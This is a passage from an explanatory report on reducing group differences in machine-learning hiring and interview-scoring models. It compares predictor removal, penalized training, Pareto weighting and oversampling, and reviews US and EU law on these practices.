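|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.509 | about 0.53 | 0.047 | about 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.468 | about 0.51 | 0.088 | about 0.04 |
| 0.13 | 0.443 | 0.501 | 0.113 | 0.055 |
| 0.07 | 0.418 | 0.488 | 0.138 | 0.068 |

In the last two rows, the confidence intervals for the two methods' validities don't overlap, and the methods also produce similar age gaps and other ethnic gaps. These other gaps differ more between the methods in the first two rows, so those comparisons are rougher.

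An employer that passes half of its White applicants would reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 with a penalty of β = 1. Validity would be r = 0.521, compared with about 0.48 if the employer removed predictors instead. If it took only the top tenth, r would be about 0.50 with the penalty and 0.44 with removal. At those validities, the top-scoring quarter of applicants would have ratings about 0.64 standard deviations above average with the penalty and 0.56 with removal.

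At β = 100, the strongest setting, r was 0.48 and none of the remaining gaps was clearly different from zero. Linear concept erasure, which would erase all the group directions, should therefore leave r at roughly the same value.

### Why changing the weights costs less

Deleting a predictor is the same as setting its weight to zero. Multipenalty optimization therefore searches all the models that removal can produce, along with many that keep part of a predictor's weight.

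A small example shows how partial weights help. Three uncorrelated predictors each have a validity of 0.3, and their group differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The formulas for a combined score give these results:

| Approach | Weights | Validity (r) | Group difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three, maximize validity | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Drop the first and refit | 0, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
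| Reweight to the same gap | 0.11, 0.49, 0.87 | 0.439 | 0.212 |
| Reweight to the same validity | 0.06, 0.47, 0.88 | 0.424 | 0.179 |
| Drop the first two | 0, 0, 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Reweight to no gap | −0.18, 0.37, 0.91 | 0.329 | 0 |

After the first predictor is dropped, refitting gives the other two equal weights because they predict equally well, even though only the second has a gap. Reweighting instead moves weight from the second predictor to the third, which lowers the gap enough to keep a small weight on the first. An example with only two predictors wouldn't show this, because their relative weight determines both the gap and the validity.

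The same thing happened in the teacher data. These are the weights on four of the predictors, in the units of the earlier table of ratios:

| Predictor | No penalty | β = 0.3 | β = 10 | Under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1199 | 70.2 | 55.5 | 29.8 | Deleted within the first 500 |
| 4033 | 37.0 | 30.1 | 22.5 | Deleted soon after 500 |
| 525 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 | Deleted in the first round |
| 326 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | Deleted in the first round |

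Predictor 1199, which removal deleted early, kept 42% of its weight at β = 10.

Rottman and colleagues' second reason is that a model retrained after predictors are removed can rebuild part of the gap from those that remain. With the penalty, rebuilding the gap increases the total loss that training minimizes.

### Where the guarantee ends

The penalty is guaranteed to do at least as well as removal only on the training data, and only as measured by the formula that training minimizes. If the penalized model and the removal model have the same group term, the penalized model can't have a higher total for the first two terms. This doesn't guarantee a higher r among new applicants, or a better adverse impact ratio at a particular cutoff. In the teacher data, the penalty's advantage also held for 9,898 people who weren't in the training data.

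The penalty's effect may carry over less well when samples are small. If the training data include only 50 Black applicants, the measured gap is partly chance, and the penalty will adjust the weights to cancel that part too. A developer can add a similar penalty to a neural network, but the linear model's guarantee of a single best solution no longer applies, so training may not find the best one.

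The trial probably also overstates the disadvantage of removal. Its ranking rule ignored the size of each predictor's weight, so it deleted important predictors as readily as trivial ones. In the three-predictor example, where the deleted predictor is the obvious choice, removal lowers validity by 0.095 and reweighting to reach the same gap lowers it by 0.081. Reweighting therefore avoids only about 15% of the loss, rather than half. Nobody appears to have used the same interview data to compare the penalty with a removal rule that accounts for each predictor's usefulness.

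A method that keeps every predictor can still lose a lot of validity. Lin and Stinar kept them all for the mathematics course, and their predictions were worse than guessing.

### Choosing weights for a small set of tests

Employers with a handful of test scores can use an older method called Pareto weighting, which De Corte, Lievens and Sackett described in 2007. A computer finds a series of weightings, each with the highest validity possible at a given adverse impact ratio, and the employer chooses one. The calculation needs only the correlations among the predictors, their validities and group differences, the share of applicants the employer will hire, and the share who belong to the minority group.

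The usual version doesn't allow negative weights. In the three-predictor example, closing the gap completely requires a weight of −0.18 on the first predictor, so applicants would lose points for doing well on a test that predicts good performance. The best weight on that predictor is negative for any target gap below about 0.13. In that range, an employer that rules out negative weights should drop the predictor and give the second one less weight than an ordinary refit would. For a gap of 0.10, the weights are 0, 0.33 and 0.94, and the validity is 0.383. Removing a predictor is therefore sometimes part of the best solution, provided the remaining weights aren't then refitted for validity alone.

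Zhang and colleagues, who also studied Pareto weighting, cite a 2014 finding that it can as much as double the proportion of minority hires while maintaining expected performance. An employer could get such a gain without losing validity only if it wasn't already using the most valid weights, for example if it had been counting every test equally. An employer already using regression weights would have to give up some validity. The method helps most when the predictors differ widely in their validities and group differences.

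Weights that work well in one sample usually work less well in the next, which statisticians call shrinkage. Zhang and colleagues report results from a 2017 study by Song and colleagues, who derived Pareto weights for five common predictors in one sample and applied them to another:

| People in the first sample | Fall in validity | Fall in adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
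| 100 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.43 |

The ratio shrank much more than validity did, and it shrank most for the weights that raised it most. With 40 people, the weights that maximized the ratio produced 2.15 in the first sample and 0.91 in the second. Even with 500 people, a fall of 0.08 would lower an expected ratio of 0.85 to 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer should therefore aim well above 0.8 and recheck the ratio among actual applicants.

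Reducing adverse impact lowers validity even with more complex algorithms. When Zhang and colleagues simulated hiring 30% of applicants, raising the required adverse impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.37.

### Changing who is in the training data

A developer can also keep the same predictors and training method but change the mix of people in the training data. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues tested this in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), with 2,501 applicants for US service-industry jobs. The applicants had answered five questions on video and completed 16 self-report scales. The criterion was whether the organization had passed them to the next stage, which it had done for 60% of White, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants.

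The researchers added extra Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, until the training data had the pass rates they wanted. Some were copies of real applicants, and others were artificial, with values at a random point between those of two similar real applicants. The researchers trained 9,702 models using different algorithms, predictors and pass rates, and tested each on applicants it hadn't been trained on. The table shows the most accurate model for each type of predictor when the top-scoring half of applicants pass. "Balanced" means all three groups had equal pass rates in the training data.

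| Predictors | Training data | Accuracy | Black–White impact ratio | Hispanic–White impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Original | 60.2% | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Questionnaires | Balanced | 58.7% | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Interview text | Original | 69.6% | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| Interview text | Balanced | 69.7% | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Both | Balanced | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

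Balancing the pass rates helped a little but left every ratio below 0.8. The researchers then made the Black and Hispanic pass rates 40% higher than the White rate. For the model that used both types of predictor, this raised the ratio between all non-White applicants and White applicants from 0.688 to about 0.79 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Artificial applicants worked about as well as copies, and making the groups equal in size added only about 0.01 to the ratios.

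The effect is probably small because balancing changes each group's average outcome but not the differences between people who pass and people who fail within the group. If a questionnaire scale separates successful from unsuccessful applicants in every group, it still gets weight in the model, and a group that scores lower on the scale still gets lower scores from the model.

These results can't be compared directly with those of the teacher trial, because accuracy here means agreement with the organization's past decisions. Always guessing "fail" would match those decisions 50.6% of the time. If the decisions were unfair, some of the drop in accuracy is not a real loss. Hickman and colleagues list removing predictors that reveal group membership among the alternatives researchers should test next.

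### The penalty in a commercial product

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, reports results for interview scoring models that HireVue built with multipenalty optimization. The models cover 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. Thirty trained raters scored real applicants' recorded answers against written examples of weak and strong responses, and the models learned to predict those ratings from the transcripts. Two psychologists compared several values of β for each model and chose one that left only a small gap with little loss of accuracy.

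The models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average. Across sex, age and ethnicity, the largest gap between groups was 0.14, and the average gap was close to zero. In five organizations, the scores had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.24 with measures of work performance, such as customer satisfaction and supervisors' ratings. The uncorrected figure for cognitive ability tests in this century's studies is 0.16, though the jobs and measures differ.

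This is useful evidence that interview scores can have small gaps and still predict performance, but weak evidence that the penalty narrows gaps, because the human ratings already had almost none, averaging 0.02. Liff and colleagues don't compare their group differences with those of models trained without the penalty, so the small gaps may be mostly due to the questions, the rating scales and the raters' training. In the teacher data, by contrast, the Black–White gap in the ratings was 0.444. A developer who can train a model on carefully made ratings with a small gap may have little need to remove predictors or add a penalty.

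### When removal is still the better choice

Unlike reducing a predictor's weight, dropping it can save money. In the three-predictor example, keeping the first test at a weight of 0.11 raises validity by 0.015, but every applicant still has to take it. If the test takes an hour, the employer may reasonably prefer to drop it. This argument doesn't apply to words in an interview, which cost nothing extra to collect.

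Removal also works with any algorithm, because the developer just deletes some columns and gives the rest to whatever software the employer already uses. Adding a penalty requires changing the quantity that training minimizes, which many commercial tools don't allow.

Removing predictors is also easier to explain than using the penalty. An employer can show an auditor the list of deleted predictors, and the auditor can confirm that the model doesn't use them. The penalty changes the weights on all 16,285 predictors at once, sometimes in ways that are hard to defend. For example, the weight on predictor 326 changed from negative to positive even though the ratings hadn't changed. If predictor 326 is a word, applicants who use it would gain points because that narrows a gap, with no evidence that they teach better. Removal has less of an advantage when the list is long, and Rottman and colleagues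 concede that changes to thousands of predictors are hard to interpret with either method.

The case for removal is strongest for content unrelated to the job. The penalty acts only on group averages, so a model can keep giving points for "my husband" if other words offset its effect on the gap between men and women. A woman who doesn't mention a husband would still score lower than one who does. Deleting the phrase removes that difference, although retraining may shift some of the phrase's weight to similar ones.

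A developer can combine the two methods by first deleting predictors that experts judge irrelevant to the job, whatever their group differences, and then training on the rest with a penalty. Relevant predictors with large gaps would keep part of their weight. Rottman and colleagues tested removal and the penalty only separately, though they note that developers can use techniques from different stages together.

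## Is removal lawful?

In the United States, an employer can probably lawfully remove predictors because of group differences if it does so before scoring any applicant. But the courts don't appear to have ruled on the practice, and the federal government's position has moved against it since 2025.

### Group data in design and in scoring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It bans disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of one of these characteristics. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a ban on adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, based on the same characteristics.

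Suppose men average 50 points on a test and women 54, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If a developer norms the scores separately by sex, a raw score of 55 becomes 0.5 for a man and 0.1 for a woman. They gave identical answers but have different scores because the software used their sex to calculate them. The 1991 Act forbids this. If the developer instead drops the questions with the largest sex difference, a man and a woman who give the same answers still get the same score, and the software doesn't need their sex to calculate it.

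Hickman and colleagues draw the legal line at the same point. In their view, a developer may use group data to build and test a model, but an employer could hardly defend a method that needs an applicant's group at the moment of scoring. For US hiring, that has these consequences:

| Method | Does scoring require the applicant's group? | Likely lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing predictors | No | Yes |
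| Penalizing group differences during training | No | Yes |
| Oversampling successful minority applicants | No | Yes |
| Transforming predictors separately for each group | Yes | No |
| Training a separate model for each group | Yes | No |
| Setting a separate cutoff for each group | Yes | No |

Some legal scholars argue that separate models could be lawful. Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree.

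### The argument that the law encourages removal

Title VII also covers harm that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call such unintended harm disparate impact, and Congress wrote the rule against it into Title VII in 1991.

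The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of such a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

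The third step gives employers a reason to look for predictors they can do without, as do the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, employers should choose, where possible, a procedure with equal validity and smaller group differences. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, suggested adjusting algorithms during development to reduce adverse impact. Hickman and colleagues warn that an employer could face liability if it considered a model with less adverse impact and rejected it.

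Iterative predictor removal produces a series of such models. In the teacher trial, the first 100 deletions narrowed the average gap slightly and lowered validity by only 0.004. A rejected applicant's lawyer could argue that the model with 100 deletions is equally valid and ask why the employer kept the original. That argument would be much harder to make for the model with 4,000 deletions, which lowered validity by 0.138. The Guidelines therefore support light removal better than heavy removal.

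### The argument that removal is discrimination

The main case on the other side is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to promote. White firefighters did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Court left open whether the Constitution would allow this even with that evidence, which matters to public employers such as school districts.

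An employer is in much the same position as New Haven if it scores real applicants, dislikes the racial pattern in the results, deletes predictors and rescores the same people. Hickman and colleagues therefore advise making such changes before the system goes into use. *Ricci* supports treating earlier changes differently, because the Court wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

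The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to change the racial balance. On this view, a final formula that ignores race is still discriminatory because the developer chose it for its racial effect.

The authorities the office cites for this are less direct than *Ricci*. One is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision. Another is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. In that case, a selective public high school in Virginia dropped its admissions test amid concern about how few Black and Hispanic students it admitted, and a federal appeals court upheld the new policy. Both cases also concern what governments may do, while most employers are private. But *Callais* limited liability for discriminatory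 results in voting to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intent, and the office wants courts to read Title VII the same way.

White and male applicants can bring claims over removal on the same terms as anyone else. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), as Sullivan & Cromwell summarize it, a unanimous Supreme Court held majority-group and minority-group plaintiffs to the same standard of evidence in disparate-treatment cases. A White applicant who would have passed under the full model would still have to prove that the employer deleted predictors because of race. The developer's records could supply much of that proof, since they list each deleted predictor with the group difference that led to its deletion.

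The legal risk probably depends on how the developer chooses which predictors to remove. Iterative predictor removal deletes words that favor the higher-scoring group and keeps words that favor the lower-scoring one, which a court could see as skewing the result toward the lower-scoring group. The employer could reply that the rule isn't tied to any race, because it would help White applicants if they scored lower. That defense would not be available for the procedure in the Golden Rule settlement, which ranked test items by their Black–White difference. An employer has a stronger defense if it deletes a phrase such as "my husband" because the phrase has nothing to do with teaching. That reason would hold even if men and women used the phrase equally often.

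Hickman and colleagues reviewed the law in 2024 and found no case law on whether developers may use group data in this way. There still seems to be none. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion cites no ruling about an algorithm, or about an employer that dropped predictors before scoring anyone, though a ruling against such an employer would have been its best evidence. But a lower court could have decided a case that the opinion doesn't mention.

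### What lost validity does to the defense

Removing predictors helps an employer at the first step of a disparate-impact case if it closes the gap between groups. If a large gap remains, the employer has to defend a model that predicts less well than the original. In the teacher data, 1,000 deletions lowered validity to 0.509, but an employer that passes half of its White applicants would still have an adverse impact ratio of only 0.73 for Black applicants.

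A validity of 0.509 is still strong evidence that scores are related to the job. Removal is riskier for an employer whose model starts out weak. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a score generally counts as related to performance only if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 rated employees, the correlation must be at least about 0.20. A model that starts at 0.25 meets that standard, but it would no longer do so if it lost a quarter of its validity, as the teacher model did over 4,000 deletions, and fell to about 0.19.

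Employers can also defend a selection procedure by showing that its content matches the work. Hickman and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence, including a job analysis that links the job's requirements to the assessment. Removing predictors can weaken this defense too. If a developer deletes words about planning lessons because groups use them at different rates, the interview score covers less of what teachers do.

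The overprediction that removal causes carries less legal risk than adverse impact does. Hickman and colleagues suspect that most organizations would rather have predictive bias than adverse impact, because no statute deals with predictive bias. They add that predictive bias can still weaken the argument that a score is valid.

The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law would make the employer's defense much easier. A practice would only have to be a rational way of serving a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, knowledge tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. The applicant would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost, and would lose if that were reasonably debatable. Even the loss of 0.004 in validity after 100 deletions might then justify keeping the full model. An employer that accepted this reading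 would see less legal reason to remove predictors and more legal risk in removing them.

### What federal agencies did in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then took down a May 2023 document that had encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the agency also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

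The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The office called the Uniform Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. Among other complaints, it said they require too much paperwork, counting 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. It argued that such burdens push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits.

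On June 29 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. The guidelines had allowed employers to adopt practices that eliminate actual or potential adverse impact, and predictor removal fits that description well. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines among ten actions that the EEOC planned for the coming year. Seyfarth describes two related proposals, one of which would rescind the parts that interpret the law. According to an undated Law360 report, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel issued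 its opinion in June. An employer that relies on them needs to check whether the EEOC has since rescinded them.

The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations for federal hiring but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

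On October 28 the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on criminal records, a predictor that employers had often dropped or restricted because of its racial impact. The agency said employers didn't have to abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance.

None of these actions repeals Title VII. Crowell & Moring point out that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still face liability for disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, makes the same point about AI screening in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the legal test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires. Applicants can also sue without the agency's support.

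The June opinion doesn't cover age either. A separate statute protects older workers, and the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under it in 2005. The age gap was the second largest in the teacher data, so an employer with a similar model would still have a reason to reduce that gap.

Universities and lenders also face less federal pressure than before. In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for organizations that receive federal money, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains. The Education Department rescinded its rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate-impact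 cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### State and city rules

State and local laws can still require employers to measure the group differences that federal agencies now tell them to ignore. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may require employers to keep collecting data on race and sex.

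New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools and a published summary of the results. According to Hickman and colleagues, the auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, for groups that make up at least 2% of the data. The employer doesn't have to change anything, whatever the audit finds. Comparing combinations could still reveal gaps that a developer missed when using iterative predictor removal. In the teacher trial, Rottman and colleagues measured gaps by ethnicity, age and sex separately, so a model could look fair to Black applicants and to women and still show a gap for Black women.

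Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, so employers there may have to remove at least zip codes from their predictors. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 make an employer's testing for bias, and its response to the results, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Removing predictors after a test showed a gap would be one such response.

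### The European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination corresponds roughly to disparate treatment, and Hickman and colleagues conclude that the ban on it rules out transforming predictors separately for each group. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses means that are appropriate and necessary. If removing predictors narrows the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, the employer will find it harder to argue that the original model was necessary.

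Group data is harder to get in the EU than in the United States. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion and health as sensitive, and generally forbids processing such data without a specific legal ground. Sex and age aren't classed as sensitive, so a developer can calculate sex and age gaps more easily. Inferring ethnicity from names and video stills, as Rottman and colleagues did, would probably count as processing sensitive data.

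The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Their developers may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A developer could rank and remove predictors under these terms, but might need to collect the data again to check whether the gap had returned among new applicants.

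Most of the Act's rules for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the exception to other AI systems, so a developer needs to check which version applies before collecting the data.
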